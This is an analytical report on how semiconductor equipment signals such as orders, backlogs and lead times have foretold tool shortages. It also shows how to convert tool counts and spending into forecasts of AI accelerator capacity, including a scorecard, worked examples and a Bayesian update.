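Longer lead times were the earliest signal and the easiest to dismiss. SEMI (2025) presented them, alongside normal inventories, as signs of a healthier supply chain preparing for growth. That was a reasonable view of a small survey, but it shows that outsiders can have the right figure and still not recognise a shortage.

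Two weeks after SEMI's modest forecast for 2027, an analyst asked Lam Research whether a lack of clean rooms would limit spending in 2026. Lam answered that buildings were more likely than tools to hold back a faster expansion, because its tools generally took less time to deliver than a fab took to build. "Maybe we're not going to be the bottleneck," it said, according to the *Earnings call transcript*. Customers' down payments had fallen by about $100 million that quarter, and Lam expected them to fall further.

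Lam's answer was partly right, since clean rooms were probably the main limit in early 2026. But a chipmaker with space in an existing fab would have been wrong to assume it could delay ordering. The drop in down payments did not signal the longer waits nine months later.

ASML's bookings were the strongest signal of the winter. ASML attributed them to a marked increase in customers' medium-term capacity plans, but its 2026 sales forecast showed no sign of a shortage. The bookings and the October warning both came from ASML, so the 8.6 months between them are better evidence about lithography than about etchers.

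The evidence for both shortage dates is weaker than for the one in 2000. The July report relies on unnamed sources, and ASML's October warning is a forecast. If waits for most tools turn out to have been normal in the summer of 2026, the hits counted for this episode will have to be recounted as false alarms.

### The scorecard

The table lists the results by measure. It uses the July 2026 date for the latest episode and leaves out ASML's October warning, which nobody can judge until 2027.

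| Measure | Hits, with warning | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI's book-to-bill ratio | 1999 (10.5 months) | Upturn of 2017 | 2002 |
| Backlog | ASML, January 2000 (6 months) | Applied Materials, 2000 (published too late) | ASML, January 2001 |
| ASML's quarterly bookings | January 2026 (6 months) | – | January 2024 |
| Down payments and deferred revenue | – | Lam Research, 2025 to 2026 | KLA and Lam Research, mid-2023 |
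| Purchase commitments | KLA, spring 2026 (about 3 months) | – | – |
| Level of spending forecasts | – | SEMI, October 2025 | – |
| Upward revisions to forecasts | SEMI, April 2026 (3–4 months) | – | SEMI, March 2024 |
| Survey of delivery times | SEMI, September 2025 (about 10 months) | – | – |
| Executives' statements | – | Lam Research, October 2025 | ASML, January 2001; ASML, 2022 (for 2024) |

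In total, the measures had six hits, five misses and seven false alarms. Orders and backlog gave five to eleven months of warning when they were right, but each also produced a false alarm. Advance payments have the worst record of the financial measures. Purchase commitments and the delivery-time survey have no false alarms, but each has only one hit and a short public record.

Executives' past statements are a reason for caution about ASML's October warning. In January 2001 the company said demand exceeded its capacity just before orders collapsed, and in 2022 it overestimated how long the shortage would last for at least some tools. One important difference is that Dunn was already reporting softer demand in 2001, whereas ASML's customers were still raising their forecasts in October 2026.

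### Few episodes and dates chosen in hindsight

The scorecard covers only three shortages, in 2000, 2021 to 2022 and 2026. Even a measure that had given warning of all three would have proved little. One that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in 20 tries:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.05

No measure in the table comes close to that record. Four of the six hits also depend on the July 2026 report, so they amount to one success.

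The warning times also depend on the dates assigned to the shortages in hindsight. The 2000 shortage is dated to July because ASML happened to discuss its lenses that month. If its customers were already struggling in March, the backlog published in January gave two months of warning instead of six. For 2021 and 2022, the warning was either four months or thirteen, depending on which of two plausible dates is used.

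Alarm levels are just as easy to adjust in hindsight. Raising the level for the book-to-bill ratio from 1.2 to 1.3 would remove the false alarm of 2002, when the ratio was 1.28, and keep the correct one of January 2000, when it was 1.34. Nobody had a reason to choose 1.3 beforehand. Comparing orders with their earlier peak is better justified because it accounts for spare capacity, but that rule also comes from looking at the 2002 failure.

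### Alarms that fail because suppliers respond

Some false alarms may be useful warnings. If toolmakers see orders rising and expand in time to prevent a shortage, the signal looks wrong even though it helped. A scorecard like this one would then underrate the best measures.

Orders and deliveries after a warning can show whether suppliers prevented a shortage or the warning was wrong. Deliveries should rise while orders stay high in the first case, and orders should fall in the second.

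| Alarm | Orders afterwards | Deliveries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's backlog, January 2001 | Cancellations and postponements | Down 57% in 2001 |
| SEMI's ratio, June 2002 | Down 38% in a year | Down about 15% in a year |
| ASML's bookings, January 2024 | Down from €9.2 billion to €2.6 billion in three quarters | In line with ASML's forecast for the year |

None of the three looks like a shortage that suppliers prevented. The 2017 upturn fits that description better, since billings rose quickly and there is no record of a general shortage of new tools. However, the ratio had not reached the alarm level beforehand.

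A warning of six to ten months may give toolmakers enough time to hire assembly workers, but makers of precision parts need two to three years to expand, which is longer than any warning in the scorecard. This fits ASML's experience in 2000, when it increased its workforce by 47% and its deliveries by 70% but still ran short of lenses. ASML was also building a new factory, which was in production by January 2002, after deliveries had fallen by more than half.

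ASML's October 2026 warning could become the clearest test of the objection. It concerns supply up to two years ahead, and ASML is already looking for ways to add more capacity in 2028 than it had planned. If scanners are plentiful that year while ASML is delivering at least the 110 or so low-NA EUV scanners implied by its earlier plans and its order book is still full, the warning will have helped to prevent the shortage. If they are plentiful but ASML is delivering far fewer because customers have postponed their orders, the warning will have been another false alarm.

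## Using equipment data to forecast AI computing capacity

A new etcher starts to add to the supply of AI accelerators roughly 8 to 17 months after it ships. In that time, engineers must install it, wafers must pass through it and many other tools, and packaging plants must join the finished silicon to memory. Tools delivered at the end of 2026 will therefore mostly affect accelerator supply between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

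### From tools to computing power

Three lines of arithmetic connect a count of tools with computing power:

wafers per year = tools × wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ passes per wafer

accelerators per year = wafers × share for AI × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

added computing power = accelerators × performance of each

A forecaster calculates the first line for each class of tool and uses the lowest result. The second line covers only logic chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging plants also limit the number of accelerators, so the forecaster uses the smallest of the logic, HBM and packaging limits.

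Most public values for these terms come from two research groups. Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents estimates of the wafers, memory and packaging that went into AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The other group, SemiAnalysis, tracks chip factories. Its founder, Dylan Patel, worked through the numbers for EUV scanners in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* in March 2026. That month, his colleagues Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated how much of TSMC's 3nm output goes to AI in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Most new accelerators use the 3nm process.

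| Term | Meaning | Published value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Installed, working machines of one class | 250–300 EUV scanners in early 2026 | Patel |
| Wafers per hour | Wafers that one tool processes in an hour | About 75 for an EUV scanner | Patel |
| Hours in use | Hours a year that the tool runs | About 90% of the year, or 7,900 hours | Patel |
| Passes per wafer | Times each wafer goes through that class of tool | About 20 EUV passes for a 3nm wafer | Patel |
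| Share for AI | Part of the wafers that becomes AI chips | Just under 60% of 3nm wafers in 2026, 86% in 2027 | Chiam and colleagues |
| Die yield | Share of dies, the pieces cut from a wafer, that work | 50–85% | Epoch AI |
| Packaging yield | Share of accelerators that survive packaging | 95–99% for the mature process | Epoch AI |

CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for accelerators, mounts logic dies and HBM side by side. TSMC put the yield of CoWoS at 98% in May 2026 (Taipei Times, 2026). That figure understates the losses from packaging failures, because a failed package also destroys the working dies and memory inside it.

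The number of dies per wafer depends on die size. Epoch AI's older study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a figure of 28 working dies per wafer for Nvidia's H100 accelerator. At that rate, a wafer would yield 14 accelerators that each use two dies of that size. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 14 accelerators per wafer for Google's TPU v7 but only about six for Nvidia's new Rubin. Rubin's figure is probably lower partly because Rubin systems also need 3nm wafers for their processors and network chips. A forecaster who counts only accelerator dies could overestimate a fab's output by a factor of two.

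### How long each step takes

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order to delivery of an etch or deposition tool | About 12 months in 2026 | Unnamed industry sources in the press |
| Installation and qualification | 3–9 months | Assumption |
| Processing a wafer from start to finish | 3–5 months | Assumption |
| Finished logic wafer to sale of the accelerator | 8–14 weeks | Epoch AI |
| HBM to sale of the accelerator | 8–16 weeks | Epoch AI |
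| Start of packaging to sale of the accelerator | 6–10 weeks | Epoch AI |

The last three rows overlap, so only the longest path counts. Installation is the least certain step. Patel says only that ASML takes each EUV scanner apart, ships it on many planes, then needs many months to reassemble and test it at the customer's fab. Simpler tools should take less time.

The installation, processing and logic-wafer rows add up to 8 to 17 months from delivery to sale. A year's wait for the tool brings the total to 20 to 29 months, so a chipmaker that orders an etcher in December 2026 gets its first extra accelerators between August 2028 and May 2029. If the chipmaker also has to build the fab, construction takes two to three years by Patel's estimate, though it can order tools in the meantime. Data centres rarely add to the delay if work on them starts early enough, because Patel puts their construction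 at under a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months.

### A worked example

Suppose TSMC installs enough tools of every class to process another 10,000 3nm wafers a month, or 120,000 a year. Patel estimates that making as many Rubin systems as a one-gigawatt data centre can power requires about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. This example assumes that his 3nm figure reflects a die yield of 70%, and adjusts the figure for other yields.

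Performance per watt also improves with each chip generation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* equates growth of 2.5 to 3 times in the power used by leading AI companies with about four times as much computing capacity, which implies that capacity per watt grows 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. The low case assumes no gain.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the new capacity in its first full year | 80% | 90% | 100% |
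| Share for AI | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| 3nm wafers for AI | 57,600 | 81,000 | 103,200 |
| Die yield | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 3nm wafers per gigawatt | 77,000 | 55,000 | 45,300 |
| Gigawatts of accelerators | 0.75 | 1.47 | 2.28 |
| Performance per watt (Rubin = 1) | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| Computing power, in gigawatts of Rubin | 0.75 | 1.96 | 3.65 |

The same set of tools adds almost five times as much computing power in the high case as in the low one. The true uncertainty is smaller, because errors in the terms are unlikely to all push the result in the same direction. Even so, a precise count of tool shipments gives only a rough forecast of computing power.

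A memory shortage could lower the result further. The middle case needs 250,000 DRAM wafers. If memory makers can spare only 150,000, that is enough for 0.88 gigawatts, and two-fifths of the new logic wafers have to wait for memory or go to other products.

### Lam Research's $8 billion rule

A forecaster without wafer data can start from spending instead, using Lam Research's rule of thumb. In October 2025, chief executive Tim Archer put it at $8 billion of WFE spending for every "$100 billion in incremental data center investment", according to the *Earnings call transcript*. The $8 billion covers tools for processors and accelerators, HBM, solid-state storage and advanced packaging, while the $100 billion covers the whole data centre, including the building and its power supply.

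Lam did not publish the calculation. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how much of the $100 billion is spent on chips, and Lam's executives said they did not know the precise number. Arya put WFE spending at a mid-teens percentage of chip sales across the industry. If the figure is also 15% for AI chips, $8 billion of tools corresponds to about $53 billion of chips, roughly half the data centre's cost.

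Lam expects yearly WFE spending to rise from about $155 billion in 2026 to at least $200 billion in 2027. Taking $200 billion, the rule gives:

($200 billion − $155 billion) ÷ 0.08 = $563 billion

On this reading, the extra tool spending corresponds to at most about $560 billion of added data-centre investment. That figure falls to between $450 billion and $500 billion if each $100 billion of investment leads to $9 billion to $10 billion of tool spending, the ratio Lam thought likely by July 2026.

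The example makes three further adjustments. Tool prices seem to be rising by a few per cent a year, and the example uses 4%. Applied Materials expects leading-edge logic, DRAM and advanced packaging to make up about 80% of WFE growth, so the example assigns the other 20% to chips that AI data centres do not need. SEMI's July forecast is similar, with foundry, logic and DRAM making up 79% of growth in 2027. Finally, chipmakers can get more output from tools they already own, and the example assumes this adds as much capacity as $10 billion of new tools.

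| Adjustment, each added to those above | Calculation, $ billion | Added data-centre investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 ÷ 0.08 | $563 billion |
| Tool prices rise 4% | (200 ÷ 1.04 − 155) ÷ 0.08 | $466 billion |
| A fifth of growth is for other chips | 37.3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.08 | $373 billion |
| Existing tools produce more | (29.8 + 10) ÷ 0.08 | $498 billion |

The table uses the old ratio throughout because the increase to $9 billion or $10 billion may reflect higher tool prices. The 20% deduction is probably too small, since phones and PCs also use leading-edge logic and DRAM, although it does remove some flash-memory spending that is for data-centre storage.

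Chip prices also affect the ratio. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that chip revenue rose 22% in 2025 while shipments of silicon wafers rose only 5.4%, so revenue per wafer grew about 16%. Patel put memory at about 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026, after the price of ordinary DRAM had tripled. If all that memory had tripled in price, $100 billion of capital spending would buy what $80 billion bought before, and chipmakers would need $6.4 billion of tools to supply the chips instead of $8 billion.

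Counting only "incremental" WFE spending is a larger problem. Dividing the rise in spending by 8% assumes that chipmakers use up their tools within the year, but tools last for many years. If $8 billion of tools lets chipmakers supply another $100 billion of data centres every year, then all the spending adds capacity, not just the increase. If 40% of the $200 billion went on capacity for AI, that $80 billion of tools would support $1 trillion more data-centre investment a year, almost twice the supposed maximum.

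Patel's figures fit this second reading. He estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and that three and a half EUV scanners, costing $1.2 billion, can process the wafers for one gigawatt every year. Each $100 billion of yearly investment therefore requires $2.4 billion of scanners, or 30% of Lam's $8 billion. That share is plausible because ASML has about a fifth of the equipment market and leading-edge chips use EUV more than other chips. The $560 billion is therefore better understood as the growth in data-centre investment that matches a rise in yearly tool spending than as a ceiling on data-centre construction.

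### How published forecasts treat tools

Forecasts of AI computing power have mostly started from chips, packaging and memory, and paid less attention to the tools used to make them. Many express the total in H100-equivalents, which measure the performance of all accelerators in units of Nvidia's H100.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It used TSMC's capital spending and packaging plans and forecasts for HBM, but no tool orders, backlogs or delivery times. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending had grown by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. Epoch AI assumed that the ratio between these growth rates would hold, so 50% annual growth in spending would increase wafer capacity by 27% a year (50 × 8 ÷ 15). It projected growth of 5% to 20% a year for leading-edge wafers and 30% to 100%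 for accelerators. Its median forecast was that production by 2030 would be enough for one training run with 100 million H100-equivalents, within a range of 20 million to 400 million.

The study expected packaging and HBM, rather than wafers, to limit production. This was right for 2025, when the four largest designers of AI chips used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers (about 12% according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*). That had changed by March 2026, when Chiam and colleagues called 3nm wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI. Epoch AI had thought it plausible that AI chips would eventually dominate TSMC's best production lines, but left that scenario out of its main forecast.

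The *Compute Forecast* of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This is growth by a factor of 2.25 a year, of which it attributed a factor of 1.35 to better chips and 1.65 to higher production. A summary chart in AI 2027's *Research* breaks production down into HBM, wafers and packaging, and lists memory makers, foundries and chip designers but no toolmakers. Wafer output was projected to grow by a factor of only 1.1 a year, and AI's share of it by a factor of 1.5.

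Later estimates suggest that both groups were too cautious about production.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 5–20% (2024 study); 10% (*AI 2027*) | 53% in 2025 |
| AI's share of those wafers | 50% (*AI 2027*) | About 40% in 2025 |
| HBM | 45–60% (2024 study); 60% (*AI 2027*) | 94% in 2025, by value |
| CoWoS capacity | 60% (2024 study and *AI 2027*) | About 87% in 2025 |
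| Stock of AI computing power | 125% (*AI 2027*) | 230% |

The first four later estimates use Epoch AI's component data. Epoch AI estimates wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue by fixed prices, so any price increase makes output look higher than it was. Some of the growth also came from production lines that had been partly idle in early 2024. The last estimate, a stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, comes from the *AI Compute Growth Simulator*, a third-party page that repeats Epoch AI's figures. *AI 2027* implied almost exactly 15 million for that date, so its forecast of the stock was still right. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would reach about 220 million by the end of 2027, more than twice the forecast.

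Data on tool spending would not have corrected these errors. Worldwide sales of foundry and logic equipment rose only 8% in 2025, while leading-edge wafer output apparently rose by half. Chipmakers had bought many of the tools earlier, and the sales figure also includes equipment for mature chips. One year's growth in equipment sales is therefore not a reliable measure of that year's growth in computing power.

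SemiAnalysis builds its forecast around tools. A 3nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt need 1.1 million. The 5nm and memory wafers bring the total to about two million. One scanner can make about 591,000 passes a year (75 an hour for 7,884 hours), from which Patel gets three and a half scanners per gigawatt. He expected ASML to make about 70 scanners in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030, bringing the world total to about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives a ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year, if every scanner were used only for AI.

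ASML now plans to have the capacity to make about 110 low-NA EUV scanners in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected. If capacity stayed at that level, the world would have about 755 scanners by the end of 2030. The ceiling would rise by only 8%, to 216 gigawatts, because the installed scanners far outnumber each year's additions. ASML's October warning of a shortfall in 2027 and 2028 supports Patel's view that lithography will become the main limit around 2028 or 2029.

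Before then, SemiAnalysis expected clean rooms to matter more. Chiam and colleagues thought TSMC would be unable to add enough 3nm capacity for two years because it first had to build the space. They also described packaging as tight but easing. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* notes that in July 2026 TSMC still called packaging tight enough to limit its customers' growth. Packaging could be easing and still limit growth if TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match the wafers it expects to have. According to an earlier forecast that Creative Strategies reviewed, packaging was unlikely to remain a serious limit after 2024.

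Scanner counts can also test forecasts made without them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites an estimate of 435 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt, Patel's scanner numbers imply a maximum of about 680 gigawatts in total from 2026 to 2030. Reaching 435 gigawatts would therefore take nearly two-thirds of all EUV capacity over those five years. That is possible only if AI takes a far larger share of advanced logic and memory than it had in 2025.

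### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can combine these pieces in six steps.

1. **Choose the horizon.** The date of the forecast decides which equipment figures can still affect it.

| Computing power that arrives | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Within about a year | Output of wafers, HBM and packaging, since the tools are already in place |
| In one to two years | Tool shipments and clean-room space |
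| In two to four years | Firm orders and suppliers' expansion plans |
| Later | Fab projects and the capacity of the slowest supplier |

2. **Turn shipments into capacity.** Remove price increases, purchases for mature chips and spending that only makes existing chips more complex. For nearer dates, chipmakers' own plans offer a check. TSMC expects capacity for its 2nm and A16 processes to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, TrendForce reported. New processes start from a small base, so total leading-edge capacity will grow more slowly than that.

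3. **Discount orders by how firm they are.** Past cancellations, of a fifth of Applied Materials' backlog in 2001 and almost half of one chipmaker's soft orders, give a starting point. Suppose a supplier has firm orders for 60 tools due within a year and 40 due later, plus soft orders for 50. Counting them at 95%, 80% and 50% gives 114 tools instead of 150. If the supplier can build only 100 in that time, the forecast is 100 either way. Inflated orders distort a forecast of shipments only when the supplier has room to fill them.

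4. **Check each class of tool.** The forecast should follow the scarcest class, and clean rooms and parts need the same check.

5. **Convert wafers into accelerators.** Compare the number that logic wafers allow with the numbers that HBM and packaging allow, and use the smallest. Then shift the result forward by the delays.

6. **Update in steps.** Most of the figures appear quarterly, and each should move the forecast only as far as its record justifies. Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, describes one such routine from the energy research firm Enverus. It follows five quarterly signals, from orders for EUV scanners to the use of packaging capacity.

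### One probability update

Bayes' rule shows how far a new figure should move a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A forecaster might start with a 30% probability that a tool shortage will reduce the AI computing power added in 2028 by at least 10%, which means odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Suppose ASML then reports in January 2027 that its backlog has grown by half in a year. The forecaster judges that such growth had a 70% chance of happening if a shortage was coming. It had a 40% chance even without one, because customers might have ordered early for 2029. These probabilities are illustrative.

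0.43 × (0.70 ÷ 0.40) = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). The increase is modest because large backlogs have preceded slumps as well as shortages.

KLA then reports another jump in its commitments to buy parts. The forecaster would consider this jump, on its own, 1.5 times as likely before a shortage as otherwise. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise them to 1.13 and the probability to 53%. But both figures partly reflect the same chipmakers' plans, so the second deserves less weight. If the forecaster lowers the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2, the odds become 0.9 and the probability 47%.

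Evidence against a shortage changes the odds in the same way. If waits for etchers fell back to six months, which the forecaster considers four times as likely without a coming shortage as with one, the odds of a shortage would drop from 0.9 to 0.23 and the probability to 18%.

When equipment data change the estimated probability of a tool shortage, the forecast of computing capacity changes by less. If a shortage would cut the capacity added in 2028 by 15%, a 30% chance of one lowers the average forecast for that year's additions by 4.5%, and a 47% chance lowers it by 7%. Equipment news affects the low end of the forecast range more than the middle.

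### Objections to the link

Several developments could let AI computing power grow faster than tool deliveries imply.

**Chipmakers can get more from the tools they have.** Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3nm lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in late 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other fabs. ASML also keeps making its scanners faster, which Patel left out of his ceiling for simplicity. Upgrades that made 275 installed scanners 10% faster would add as much capacity as 27 new ones, over 40% of what ASML can build in 2026.

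This objection is correct about simple counts of new tools, but the formula can account for upgrades, because a faster scanner raises the number of wafers per hour. But upgrades do not always raise output. Faster scanners do not help if etchers are scarce, and Lam's executives said that converting flash-memory lines to chips with more layers tends to lower the number of wafers they can process.

**AI companies can take capacity from other buyers.** When AI's share of 3nm wafers rises from 60% to 86%, the number of AI wafers grows by 43% without any new tools. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 3nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would be enough to make another 700,000 Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million TPUs.

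Shifting existing capacity to AI chips probably explains much of the recent growth and is a good reason not to tie a forecast for 2026 or 2027 too closely to tool shipments. But the same capacity can be shifted only once, and when AI already uses 86% of 3nm wafers, taking the rest would add only 16%. Memory offers less room, because HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 10% fall in consumer device shipments would reduce DRAM demand by only about 3%. As the capacity available to shift runs out, growth will depend more on new tools.

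Older production lines could also add capacity. Patel thought chipmakers might return to 7nm if computing power became valuable enough, but considered it unlikely on a large scale. AI models run across many chips at once, and weaker chips lose more time sending data to one another.

**Better chip designs get more computing from each wafer.** Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators on closely related processes, but Patel estimated that Blackwell performs about 20 times better when serving certain large models at high speed. A gain of that size would outweigh almost any plausible shortage of tools.

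The 20-fold figure applies to particular models and speeds. The gain per wafer is smaller because a Blackwell accelerator contains two large dies. Average gains seem closer to the 1.35 times a year in *AI 2027*. New designs also need more memory. Chiam and colleagues expected HBM per accelerator to rise by 50% with Rubin and then about fourfold with its successor, Rubin Ultra. Better logic chips can therefore shift the shortage to the tools that make DRAM.

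**Faster AI progress could make equipment matter less.** Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips, and AI may speed up chip design and manufacturing. Applied Materials said in August 2026 that AI was helping it shorten product development and expand production faster. If such gains grew quickly, a forecast based on past delivery times and yields would be too low.

Progress in software does not change how many accelerators exist, so it belongs in a forecast of what AI can do rather than in a forecast of computing capacity. It may, however, increase the demand for tools. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to provide over five years, yet in early 2026 some AI companies agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for chips that were already two years old. He attributes this to better models, which make every chip more valuable to its user. AI's possible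 effect on manufacturing matters more to a capacity forecast. AI could shorten qualification or raise yields within a year or two, and a careful forecaster would widen the range for both to allow for larger improvements. Building a fab or expanding a supplier of precision parts still takes two years or more, which leaves less room for surprise in computing capacity due before 2029.
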